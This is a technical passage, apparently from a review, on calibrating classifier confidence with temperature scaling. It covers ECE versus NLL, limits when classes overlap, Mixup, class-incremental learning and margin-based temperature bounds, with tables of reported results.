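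ECE and NLL disagree because they weigh gaps between confidence and accuracy differently. ECE measures these gaps in percentage points, so it rises a lot when confidence on 800 inputs falls to 13 points below their accuracy. NLL depends on ratios of probabilities, so it heavily penalizes the unscaled network for assigning a 6-in-a-million chance of error to inputs it got wrong 40% of the time. Partly correcting that mistake lowers NLL by more than mild underconfidence on the other inputs raises it. With many classes, NLL also depends on the probability of the true class even when the network predicts another, while the only probability ECE uses is that of the predicted class.

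The conflict disappears if some temperature fits both groups. Berta and colleagues analyse such a case, with two equally common classes whose logits follow normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same standard deviation σ. The log-odds of the first class at logit z are then 2μz/σ², a straight line through the origin, so the temperature σ²/(2μ) removes all calibration error. With μ = 12 and σ = 8, the network is wrong 6.7% of the time and heavily overconfident, and T = 2.67 calibrates it perfectly. With unbalanced classes, the correction also needs an intercept.

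In extreme cases the fit has no finite solution. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves that a positive, finite optimal T exists only if the mean logit of the true class exceeds the average logit over all classes. With two classes, this means the margins of the correct predictions must add up to more than those of the errors. A network that gets 95 inputs right at margin 2 and 5 wrong at margin 40 fails this condition, because the correct margins total 190 and the wrong ones total 200. The best temperature is then infinite, which gives every prediction a confidence of 50% even though 95% of them are correct.

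Wrong labels have the same effect because they make confident correct predictions look like errors with large margins. In the earlier example with margin 10 and a 0.1% error rate, flipping 1% of the labels raises the fitted T from 1.45 to 2.22. Confidence falls to 0.989, which matches the accuracy measured against the corrupted labels, while the true accuracy is still 0.999. Mozafari and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of calibration labels at random and report that even a small share of wrong labels kept temperature scaling from finding a good T.

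### What the experiments of 2018 and 2026 add

Mozafari and colleagues were also early to report networks that stayed miscalibrated after temperature scaling. They proposed attended temperature scaling, which is meant to make better use of examples near the boundaries between classes when mistakes are scarce. For each class, the method adds examples from other classes if the network gives them at least a threshold probability of belonging to that class. It then fits T with a modified loss. They calibrated on a fifth of the usual test images, so we can estimate the number of errors available for fitting from each network's accuracy.

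| Network and data | Errors in calibration set (approximate) | ECE before | NLL fit: T, test NLL, ECE | Attended fit: T, test NLL, ECE |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 160 | 6.0% | 3.23, 0.301, 6.0% | 1.94, 0.271, 3.0% |
| ResNet-200, skin lesions | 90 | 8.4% | 4.93, 0.379, 8.0% | 3.55, 0.333, 1.2% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,300 | 5.9% | 1.06, 0.927, 5.4% | 1.32, 0.900, 2.0% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 0.7% | 1.65, 0.061, 0.7% | 2.83, 0.034, 0.4% |

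The first two rows resemble the two-margin example, since NLL fell sharply while ECE barely changed. VGG16's NLL before scaling was 0.427. The skin-lesion network was close to calibrated at T = 3.55, so at T = 4.93 it must have been underconfident, by about as much as it had been overconfident before scaling.

Mozafari and colleagues' numbers do not support their explanation that the fit had too few misclassified examples. With 160 errors among 2,000 labels, the formula above puts the standard error of T at 3 or 4%, far less than the gap between 3.23 and 1.94. The fit also missed on ImageNet, where it had more than 2,000 errors. The attended temperatures gave a lower test NLL in all four rows, although the standard fit is supposed to minimise NLL. Sampling noise could produce small differences of that kind, but not ones this large. An optimiser that stopped early is a more likely cause, and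 would also explain why Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had already reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet to 1.9% with ordinary temperature scaling. The study shows how much a wrong temperature harms calibration, but it is weak evidence that properly minimising NLL produces a wrong temperature.

The 2026 experiment by Guo, Tao and colleagues, described earlier, is cleaner evidence that NLL and ECE can conflict, because ECE rose as NLL fell. Training reduced NLL throughout, so failed optimisation cannot explain the rise in ECE. However, each image had its own temperature, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a single T. They also prove that the conflict can occur when inputs with similar margins include both underconfident and overconfident predictions. If enough of the predictions are underconfident, sharpening all of them lowers NLL but makes the overconfident ones more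 overconfident. This is the reverse of the two-margin example, where softening all predictions lowered NLL but made the well-calibrated majority underconfident.

### Other ways to choose the temperature

The simplest protection against an error-free calibration set is to forbid temperatures below 1, as Mattei and Loureiro suggest, so that scaling never makes the network more confident. In the example with 500 labels, the 61% of sets without errors would give T = 1 and leave the confidence at 0.99995. The limit keeps these sets from making the overconfidence worse but doesn't reduce it. It also rules out a useful adjustment for underconfident networks, such as the brain-scan classifiers with an average temperature of 0.62.

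Smoothing the labels gives a finite temperature above 1. A simple form of Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary error, both at the typical margin. With 500 correct predictions at margin 10, it gives T = 10 / log 501 = 1.61 and a 0.2% chance of error. This is a sensible guess, but it depends on the size of the calibration set, and the same 500 correct predictions would give the same answer if the true error rate were one in a million. Platt's softened targets, described earlier, work similarly.

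The amount of smoothing has to shrink as the data grow, but standard label smoothing keeps it fixed, which limits confidence no matter how much data there is. When Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted a single temperature with label-smoothed NLL on ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 14.3%, compared with 3.7% before scaling and 2.0% with ordinary NLL.

Another rule chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so only one T satisfies the rule, and finding it is as quick as minimizing the NLL. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on eight image classifiers in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. A selection of their results shows that the choice made little difference.

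| Network and data | T from NLL | T from matching | ECE before | ECE, NLL fit | ECE, matching |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-20, SVHN | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

Matching was as good or slightly better on ECE in all eight cases, by at most half a percentage point. Clarté and colleagues also describe simulated problems in which it clearly beats the NLL fit. Matching weights all inputs equally instead of by their margins, so errors with huge margins have less influence. In the two-margin example, matching lowers T from 4.36 to 3.66 and ECE from 17.0% to 14.5%, but this ECE is still worse than with no scaling. Matching also doesn't help when the calibration set contains no errors, because accuracy is then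 1 and average confidence reaches 1 only as T approaches zero.

A fit can also use only the predictions that matter most. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) fits T for a classifier that labels skin images benign or malignant, using only the images labeled benign, where errors do the most harm. Suppose the 800 inputs at margin 8 are the benign predictions and the 200 at margin 12 are the malignant ones. The fitted temperature is then 1.74, which gives the benign predictions the correct confidence of 99%. The malignant predictions still have 99.9% confidence but are only 60% accurate. The benign predictions also include only 8 errors, so the estimated chance of a missed cancer is uncertain by about a third.

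The most direct remedy is to choose the T with the lowest ECE, but this is unreliable because ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. In the two-margin example with ten equal-width bins, T = 3.64 puts both groups just inside the top bin, where underconfidence in one cancels overconfidence in the other and ECE is 0.1%. At T = 3.66, the larger group drops into the next bin and ECE jumps to nearly 15%. With a separate bin for each group, the lowest possible ECE is 8.0%, at T = 1.74, barely below the 8.8% before scaling.

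Smooth versions of ECE avoid jumps at bin edges by spreading each prediction over neighbouring bins. Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted a single temperature on ImageNet with two such losses, and also with the Brier score.

| Network | Before scaling | NLL | Brier score | Soft-binned ECE | Their smoother version |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50 | 3.65% | 2.04% | 2.31% | 3.16% | 2.12% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 5.62% | 3.73% | 3.11% | 3.10% | 3.08% |

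For the ResNet, no loss gave a lower ECE than NLL. For the transformer, the best alternative loss lowered ECE by 0.65 percentage points compared with NLL, but ECE was still above 3%. Letting the temperature vary with the margin reduced ECE to about 0.5% on both networks, so most of the remaining miscalibration came from using one temperature for every input rather than from the fitting method.

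## Why the best possible temperature fails when classes overlap

Even a perfectly fitted temperature can leave a network's probabilities far from the true ones. Chidambaram and Ge prove this in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (ICLR 2024). Their theorem holds even when the temperature is fitted using the true class probabilities instead of a finite set of labels. The remaining error grows with the overlap between classes and with the number of classes.

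### Classes that share inputs

Two classes overlap when the same input can belong to either, as with a photograph so blurred that people disagree about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Chidambaram and Ge's simplest example arranges k classes in pairs along a line. The inputs of one class are spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, and those of its partner over the same interval shifted by α. The pairs are far apart, so no input can belong to more than two classes. The overlap within a pair shrinks from complete at α = 0 to none at α = 1. An input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, and a model can't tell which, however much training data it has.

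A network that fits every training label cannot represent this uncertainty at its training points. In the shared stretch, it learns to predict A with near-certain confidence at the points that happened to be labeled A, and B with the same confidence at the others. If that confidence extends to nearby inputs, the network's predictions for new inputs in the stretch will also be near-certain, but only half of them will be correct.

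There is some evidence that the confidence extends beyond the training images. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained five kinds of image network to zero training error on 5,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They then drew random points at increasing distances from each training image. The average probability of the image's own label stayed close to 1 for about 20 to 30% of the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The same happened when they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones.

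However, these tests used random directions, and new photographs do not differ from training photographs by random noise. According to the same paper, an adversary can flip a prediction on CIFAR by moving an image about 0.1 in a chosen direction, although the nearest images with different labels are at least about 10 away. The experiments therefore make local confidence plausible, but they do not show how far it extends towards real images.

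### One hundred classes, two of them plausible

Error in the theorem is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities to the scaled ones, averaged over inputs. This is how much higher the scaled network's expected NLL is than that of a model that outputs the true probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose there are 100 classes, and an input is equally likely to belong to class A or class B. The network gives A a logit of 13.2 and each of the other 99 classes a logit of 0, a margin typical of the CIFAR-100 training images described earlier. Before scaling, A has probability 0.9998 and B has about two in a million, so the divergence is 5.9 nats.

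Raising the temperature takes probability away from A. But B has the same logit as the 98 impossible classes, so the freed probability spreads evenly over all 99. If A keeps probability c, B gets (1 − c)/99, and

divergence = ½ ln(0.5 / c) + ½ ln(0.5 × 99 / (1 − c)).

The divergence is lowest at c = ½, where it is ½ ln 99, or about 2.3 nats. This requires T = 13.2 / ln 99 = 2.87. A now has the correct probability, but B has 0.005 instead of 0.5. If the classes were diagnoses, a doctor could not use these probabilities to tell B from the 98 diagnoses that the evidence rules out.

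The argument works only when there are many classes. With two, all the probability that A loses goes to B, so c = ½ matches the truth exactly and the divergence is zero.

The next table extends the example to partial overlap, under the assumptions that every input has the same margin, the losing logits are all equal, and the network is always right outside the shared region. The overlap, 1 − α, is the share of each class's inputs that lie in that region. The last column gives the divergence of a model that assigns every class the same probability.

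| Number of classes | Best T, 10% overlap | Best T, 50% overlap | Best T, complete overlap | Uniform guess, complete overlap |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 1.94 | 3.45 | 6.21 |

The small values for two classes at partial overlap arise because clear and ambiguous inputs receive the same confidence, which also caused the grouping loss in the earlier example with easy and hard groups. The rest of each value comes from probability assigned to impossible classes, and this part grows with the logarithm of the number of classes.

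The best temperature makes confidence equal to accuracy throughout the table, so ECE is zero. The remaining error is in how the network divides the rest of the probability among the other classes, which ECE does not measure. Chidambaram and Ge's result, which they call a failure of calibration, concerns the whole set of class probabilities. It does not imply that a well-chosen temperature leaves the network overconfident in its predictions.

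The example also depends on B's logit being no higher than those of the impossible classes. If B's logit were 13.2 above the other 98 and A's were 13.2 above B's, the best temperature would be 4.6 and the divergence 1.06 nats. If B's lead over the other 98 were five times A's lead over B, the divergence would be 0.22 nats. A single temperature can therefore recover much of the uncertainty when the network has learned which class is the plausible alternative.

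### The lower bound and its proof

The theorem assumes that the network is an interpolating model as defined earlier, with a lead of more than log k on every training example and losing logits within a constant of one another. It also assumes that the network is locally regular, which means that around a fixed share of the training points in each overlapping region, the logit of the training label changes very little within a small radius, for all but about 1/k of the nearby inputs of that class.

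In the example on a line with N training points, the radius is k/(4N). Each class has about N/k points on its interval, so the radius is about a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring points of the same class.

Under these assumptions, Chidambaram and Ge prove that every such network satisfies

expected divergence ≥ Θ((1 − α − 1/k) log k),

even at the best possible temperature. The symbol Θ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor that does not depend on k. The guarantee can fail for an unlucky draw of training data, but the chance of this is tiny when N is much larger than k.

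The proof uses small neighbourhoods around training points of class A in the region shared with B. Each neighbourhood is k/(2N) wide, so the chance that a given training example belongs to B and falls inside it is at most 1/(2N). With N examples, the probability that no B point falls there is at least 1/2. A substantial part of the shared region is therefore close to an A point with no B point nearby, and the network can predict A with high confidence throughout it.

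Half the new inputs in these neighbourhoods actually belong to B, so the loss there includes ½ × (−log p_B), where p_B is the scaled probability of B. No temperature can make p_B much larger than 1/k:

- If T is below 1, A's lead of more than log k becomes even larger, which puts p_B below 1/k.
- If T is at least 1, every other losing class has a logit within some constant C of B's, so its probability is at least e^(−C) times p_B. There are k − 2 such classes, and all the probabilities must sum to 1, so p_B is at most about e^C / k.

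In both cases −log p_B is at least about log k − C. The neighbourhoods cover a share of the inputs proportional to 1 − α, which gives the main term of the bound. The true uncertainty between two equally likely classes is log 2, so subtracting it does not change how the bound grows with k. The term −1/k accounts for the inputs that the regularity assumption exempts.

The argument needs the large margin only to rule out temperatures below 1, which nobody would choose for an overconfident network. Above 1, it relies entirely on the losing logits being nearly equal. In the worked example, a network with a margin of 50 has the same minimum divergence as one with a margin of 5, because the fitted temperature removes the difference in margin.

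Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled network as "asymptotically no better than random", meaning that its divergence grows at the same rate as that of a uniform guess, not that the two are equal. For 100 completely overlapping classes, the divergence in the table is 2.30 nats for the scaled network and 3.91 for the guess, and the ratio approaches one half as the number of classes increases.

A more general version of the theorem covers inputs of any dimension. The classes must be roughly equally common, and a fixed fraction of them must each share at least 1 − α of their inputs with a few others. The density of each class must stay within constant factors of uniform in the shared regions, but the classes can have any shape elsewhere. The proof also shows that infinitely many networks satisfy both assumptions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds one.

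To further support local regularity, Chidambaram and Ge measured how the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit changed around training images. On average, this gap barely changed within a distance of 10. They acknowledge that a firm conclusion would require many more sampled points, and these tests again used random directions. They also do not show the most important assumption, that the losing logits stay nearly equal on ambiguous test images.

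### Mixup as a remedy

Chidambaram and Ge prove that Mixup, the training method mentioned earlier that blends images and their labels, can avoid this failure. It takes two training examples, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on the input λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. The loss is

−λ log p(y₁) − (1 − λ) log p(y₂),

where p(y₁) and p(y₂) are the probabilities that the network gives to the two labels. The best output at any point is therefore a weighted average of the labels of all the blends that land there.

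In a region shared by A and B, blends of two A points, of two B points, and of one point from each all lie close together, so both classes receive substantial probability. If the overlap is complete, the two classes are interchangeable and each receives one half on average. The other classes receive no probability, because the version of Mixup in the proof blends only examples within a bounded distance of each other. The network learns that B is the plausible alternative to A, which it could not learn by fitting isolated labels.

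In the one-dimensional example, they prove that the divergence of a network trained with ordinary Mixup is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the number of classes or how much they overlap. The higher-dimensional result uses d-Mixup, their multi-point version, which blends d + 1 examples with random weights that sum to 1. It also assumes that classes that don't overlap are far apart, that the blends cover nearly all of the data and represent overlapping classes evenly, and that the network's predictions aren't extremely confident where the blends don't reach.

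The constant in this upper bound need not be small, so the result guarantees only that the error does not grow with the number of classes. The upper bound also requires N to be much larger than k³, while the lower bound requires only that N be much larger than k. For 100 classes, k³ is a million, but CIFAR-100 has only about 50,000 training images.

Earlier experiments also gave reasons to try Mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it improved calibration across many architectures and datasets, as Wang (2023) notes in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*. But Mixup can make errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions, as in the CIFAR-10 results described above.

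### Experiments with overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge first tested their theory on two artificial classes of points in 300 dimensions. Both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the mean of the second class is shifted by μ in every coordinate, so a smaller μ means more overlap. They trained networks on 4,000 points and tested them on 1,000, setting aside 10% of the training data to fit the temperature. They did not apply temperature scaling to the Mixup networks. The table gives averages over five runs, and the best possible accuracy follows from the distance between the two means.

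| μ | Best possible accuracy | Ordinary training, scaled: NLL, ECE | Mixup: NLL, ECE | 4-Mixup: NLL, ECE |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.26, 4.1% | 0.19, 11.6% | 0.27, 19.8% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 3.73, 40.5% | 0.75, 14.8% | 0.68, 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 4.30, 46.9% | 0.82, 19.5% | 0.74, 10.2% |

At the lowest overlap, temperature scaling had a better ECE than Mixup (0.041 against 0.116) but a worse NLL. At higher overlap, its ECE and NLL both rose sharply. Histograms showed that the scaled network still gave one class a probability close to 1 for nearly every point, even when the two classes were almost indistinguishable.

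For the image experiments, they created overlap by pairing each class with another and changing a share of its training labels to the other class. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks without augmentation or weight decay for 200 passes through the data.

| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary NLL before and after scaling | Mixup NLL | Ordinary ECE after scaling | Mixup ECE |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21, 2.01 | 0.82 | 22.6% | 7.1% |
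| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.53, 3.21 | 1.31 | 35.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57, 5.95 | 1.77 | 55.4% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02, 5.50 | 2.46 | 43.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 6.97, 6.38 | 2.98 | 48.9% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78, 8.02 | 3.54 | 58.5% | 6.5% |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.76, 0.69 | 0.34 | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| SVHN | 25% | 1.84, 1.68 | 0.85 | 20.7% | 8.9% |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61, 4.18 | 1.50 | 48.0% | 13.1% |

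Mixup had lower NLL in every row and lower ECE in every row except SVHN without flipped labels. Part of its NLL advantage on the two CIFAR datasets reflects higher accuracy. But on SVHN, the ordinary networks were more accurate and still had roughly two to three times Mixup's NLL.

### Evidence that the temperatures were not optimal

A simple check casts doubt on these results. At a very high temperature, any network gives each of the k classes a probability of almost exactly 1/k, so its NLL is about ln k, which is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. A properly fitted temperature can therefore never give an NLL above ln k on its calibration set, or much above it on similar test data. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* includes the high-temperature limit in its theorem about the best temperature.

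Eight of the twelve scaled results exceed this limit. With two classes, the scaled networks had NLLs of 3.73 and 4.30, against a limit of 0.69. On CIFAR-100, the NLL was 5.50, against a limit of 4.61. Neither case involved flipped labels, so a mismatch between noisy calibration labels and clean test labels cannot explain these results. The temperatures used cannot have been the minimizing temperatures that the theorem assumes.

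In an appendix, Chidambaram and Ge argue that scaling barely changed ECE because only a large temperature would make a substantial difference, and such a temperature would not be optimal for NLL. The claim about NLL is wrong for the eight results above ln k, because even an infinite temperature would have lowered their NLL. Chidambaram and Ge also note that Guo and colleagues, who saw much larger gains, used augmentation and weight decay. That difference may explain why Chidambaram and Ge's networks were so overconfident before scaling, but not why NLL stayed above ln k afterwards.

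The image results suggest that scaling went wrong by fitting a temperature of about 1.1 in all nine rows. The NLL before scaling ranges from 0.76 to 8.78, but dividing it by the NLL after scaling always gives 1.09 or 1.10. When near-certain errors account for most of the NLL, the NLL is roughly proportional to 1/T, so this ratio is close to the fitted temperature. Networks with such different error rates should need different temperatures.

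Accidentally calibrating on training images would not produce this pattern. The networks fit those images perfectly, so the temperature would have fallen below 1 and the test NLL would have risen. A more likely explanation is that the optimiser stopped too early. If errors dominate, the NLL is approximately c/T for some constant c. An optimiser that divides the slope by the curvature then proposes a step of

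(c / T²) / (2c / T³) = T / 2,

whatever the value of c. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes only a hundredth of that step and raises T by 0.5%. Starting from 1, about 19 such steps would bring T to 1.10 on every dataset.

Chidambaram and Ge write that their implementation follows Guo and colleagues. Geoff Pleiss, a co-author of that work, published code that other packages have adapted. The version in Lightning UQ Box (*Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.temp_scaling*) uses a default learning rate of 0.01 and at most 50 iterations. Users of Pleiss's code have reported similar symptoms. In *ECE Increasing*, austinmw (2022) describes a fit whose supposedly optimal temperature of 1.229 raised NLL from 0.645 to 0.779. One commenter recommends a higher learning rate or more iterations to make the optimisation converge. These reports make it plausible that the optimiser also stopped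 too early in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, but this is still an inference from their published numbers.

The bisection search of Berta and colleagues avoids the problem because it covers temperatures up to about nine million, which is high enough to reach the uniform limit almost exactly.

A correct fit would reverse at least one of the comparisons with Mixup. At μ = 0.01, an infinite temperature has an NLL of 0.69, lower than the best Mixup variant's 0.74. Its ECE would be at most a few percentage points, compared with 10.2% for the best Mixup variant, because both confidence and accuracy would be close to one half. At μ = 0.05, an infinite temperature would also have a lower NLL than ordinary Mixup, but not lower than 4-Mixup's.

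The image comparisons are harder to correct. On SVHN with half the labels flipped, the ordinary network was right about half the time. If it gave every prediction a confidence of one half and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes, its NLL would be ln 2 + ½ ln 9 = 1.79, which is far below the reported 4.18 and fairly close to Mixup's 1.50. On CIFAR-100 without flipped labels, the uniform limit of 4.61 is well above Mixup's 2.46, and the published results do not show how far below 4.61 a proper fit would go. Mixup may therefore keep an advantage on images, but probably a much smaller one.

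The theorem is unaffected because it assumes the best possible temperature. The experiments show that networks trained to fit noisy labels become extremely overconfident and that Mixup reduces this, but they do not test the theorem. A direct test would use properly fitted temperatures, hold the overlap fixed and vary the number of classes to see whether the remaining divergence grows in proportion to log k.

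### Overlapping classes that one temperature can calibrate

Later theory by Berta and colleagues shows that overlap alone does not make temperature scaling fail. They study two equally common classes with normal distributions of the same shape, much like the artificial data above, but they use a linear classifier instead of an interpolating network. The earlier example with normally distributed logits is a special case of their result.

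Two numbers describe the classifier. Its expertise level, a, measures how well the direction of its weight vector separates the classes and determines its error rate, Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its confidence level is the length of that vector, adjusted for the spread of the data. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when the two levels are equal. If it does better than chance, dividing its logits by the ratio of confidence to expertise removes all calibration error.

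At μ = 0.05, for example, the highest possible expertise level is 0.05 × √300 = 0.87, which corresponds to an error rate of 33%. A linear classifier with that expertise and a confidence level of 8.7 would be severely overconfident, but a temperature of 10 would calibrate it perfectly if its boundary lay midway between the classes. The classifier's margin shrinks steadily towards the boundary, so it gives ambiguous inputs less confidence than clear ones. An interpolating network can lose this relationship by memorising individual labels where the classes overlap.

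With more than two classes, the corresponding correction in Berta and colleagues' analysis is matrix scaling, which can move probability towards particular classes in a way that a single temperature cannot.

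## Whether one temperature suits every input

One direct test is to sort labelled inputs into groups, fit a temperature to each group and compare the temperatures. If they are similar, one temperature suits all the groups, but if they differ widely, a single temperature leaves some groups overconfident and others underconfident.

Grouping by margin checks the straight-line condition derived earlier. With two classes, a group with margin m and accuracy a needs

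T = m / log(a / (1 − a)).

In the earlier straight-line example, T is about 4 at both margin 4 and margin 12, whereas in the plateau example, where accuracy is 90% throughout, T is 1.8 at margin 4 and 5.5 at margin 12. The test can miss some failures because it groups easy and hard inputs together when they have the same margin.

### Learning classes together or in sequence

In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) ran this test on two kinds of CIFAR-100 network. One kind was trained on all 100 classes together, and the other on ten classes at a time (class-incremental learning), with 2,000 stored images from earlier classes to limit forgetting. They sorted images into ten equal groups by margin and found the T that gave the lowest NLL in each group. The table shows six of the ten groups, averaged over five training runs.

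| Margin group | 1 (smallest) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 (largest) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| All classes together | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Ten classes at a time | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.99 | 3.82 |

The ordinary network needs a temperature of about 2 at every margin. It is clearly overconfident, but its accuracy rises with the margin as temperature scaling requires. The slightly higher value in the last group may be due to chance, since that group contains the fewest errors. In the network trained in sequence, the temperature needed more than doubles from the smallest margins to the largest. A single temperature near the middle of that range leaves small-margin predictions underconfident and large-margin predictions overconfident.

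Yun and colleagues also checked whether the fitted temperature depends on confidence when the margin is roughly fixed. They split the images into a small-margin half and a large-margin half, then split each half by confidence. In the ordinary network, the fitted temperatures for high-confidence and low-confidence images differed by at most 0.09. In the other network, they differed by 0.34 in the small-margin half and 1.05 in the large-margin half.

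A second temperature therefore did not help the ordinary network. Yun and colleagues trained a small model to assign each image one of two temperatures, but it gave every image the same one, and ECE stayed at 0.87%, about the level of sampling noise.

### Why forgetting leaves margins large

A network trained on groups of classes in sequence gradually loses accuracy on the early classes, but its confidence on them falls much less. Yun and colleagues followed images from the first group of classes through the rest of training.

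| Data | Accuracy and confidence after the first group of classes | After half the groups | After all groups |
|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8%, 96.1% | 72.7%, 92.1% | 20.4%, 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6%, 92.6% | 42.4%, 79.1% | 30.8%, 75.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.6%, 88.5% | 9.1%, 68.7% | 4.7%, 69.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network starts out slightly underconfident on these images and ends up overconfident by 71 percentage points.

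The likely reason is that learning new classes moves the boundaries between classes, which determine accuracy, while the size of the margins depends largely on the scale of the weights and features. Cross-entropy keeps pushing that scale upwards. For old classes, the loss penalises confident mistakes only on stored images. By the last stage on CIFAR-100, 90 old classes share 2,000 stored images, or about 22 each, while each new class has up to 500. The network can fit those 22 images with wide margins and still assign other images of the same class to a new class, also with a wide margin.

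After forgetting, some large-margin predictions are still almost always right, while others are confident mistakes. A single higher temperature would be enough if forgetting shrank the log-odds of a correct prediction by the same factor at every margin, but it may not. Suppose T = 2 calibrates a two-class network, so that accuracy is 88% at margin 4 and 99.8% at margin 12. If forgetting then lowers accuracy by 5 points at both margins, calibrating the small-margin group requires T = 2.5 and calibrating the large-margin group requires T = 4.1. The large-margin group requires a larger correction because its errors used to be rare.

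Yun and colleagues used the true labels to sort images into groups of classes and fitted a separate temperature to each group, but this hardly helped. ECE averaged over the ten stages was 5.9%, compared with 6.0% for a single temperature. Two images from the same old class can need different corrections if the network still recognises one but confidently mistakes the other for a new class. The comparison is imperfect, however, because each group had few calibration images.

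Even here, a single temperature accounted for most of the reduction in ECE when its calibration data were suitable. The next table gives ECE averaged over all stages. In the third column, the calibration set contains only images of the newest classes. In the last two columns, it also includes altered copies of stored images.

| Data | No scaling | One T, newest classes only | One T, with stored images | Two temperatures, with stored images |
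|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 16.1% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

On CIFAR-100, a single temperature with better calibration data removed 78% of the error, and the second temperature removed another 6%. The second temperature mattered more on CIFAR-10, where one temperature still left an ECE of 15%.

### Large margins with too little confidence

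Predictions with large margins are not always overconfident. Guo, Tao and colleagues grouped the ImageNet predictions of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by margin and drew a reliability diagram for each group. At similar confidence levels, predictions with larger margins tended to be more underconfident, the opposite of the pattern in class-incremental learning.

Two predictions can have the same confidence but different margins between their top two logits, because confidence also depends on the lower-ranked classes. Suppose input A has probabilities of 0.60 for the top class, 0.39 for a close rival and 0.01 for a third class, while input B has 0.60 for the top class and 0.004 for each of 100 others. Their margins are 0.4 and 5.0. B has no close rival, and its remaining probability is spread over classes that may all be implausible, a pattern that label smoothing would encourage.

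A single temperature can handle some cases of this kind. If the model is right on 60% of inputs like A and 90% of inputs like B, T = 0.74 raises its confidence on B to 0.90 but on A only to 0.64, because lowering the temperature removes probability from many weak competing classes much faster than from one strong one. A single temperature fails if the model is overconfident on inputs like A before scaling, because those inputs then need a temperature above 1 while inputs like B need one below 1.

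The real transformer was harder to correct than this example. Letting the temperature depend on the margin, but still fitting by NLL, lowered its ECE only from 3.73% to 3.62%. When Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted the margin-dependent temperatures with the Brier score instead, ECE fell to 0.80%. For a 50-layer ResNet, though, fitting them by NLL was enough to reduce ECE from 2.04% to 0.93%. NLL also depends on the classes other than the predicted one, so the temperature that minimizes it for a group may not calibrate the group's confidence. A test that compares temperatures across groups should therefore also compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

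### How far the margin determines the temperature

Guo, Tao and colleagues justify their use of the margin with bounds on the temperature that gives an input a chosen confidence. Let q be that confidence, K the number of classes and gⱼ the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. Scaling gives confidence q when

Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T) = S, where S = 1/q − 1

and the sum runs over the K − 1 losing classes. The smallest gap is the margin m. One term of the sum therefore equals exp(−m/T), and no term is larger, which means that

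exp(−m/T) ≤ S ≤ (K − 1) exp(−m/T).

Solving both inequalities for T gives, when q is above one half,

m / log((K − 1)/S) ≤ T ≤ m / log(1/S).

The lower bound applies when all classes except the top one have equal logits, and the upper bound when the second-ranked class is the only other class with non-negligible probability. With two classes, the bounds coincide and give the formula at the start of this section. If q is one half or less, there is no upper bound.

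The interval widens as the margin m grows, because both bounds are proportional to m. Guo, Tao and colleagues incorrectly write that it narrows. For ten classes and a target confidence of 0.8, S is 0.25 and the bounds are 0.28m and 0.72m.

| Margin | Lowest possible T | Highest possible T | Width |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 5.05 | 3.10 |
| 14 | 3.91 | 10.10 | 6.19 |

The upper bound on T is always 2.6 times the lower bound, so in relative terms the margin constrains T equally well at every size. With 1,000 classes, the ratio rises to 6.0. For widely separated logits, the margin alone therefore leaves a large range of possible temperatures, and the lower-ranked logits determine where T falls within it.

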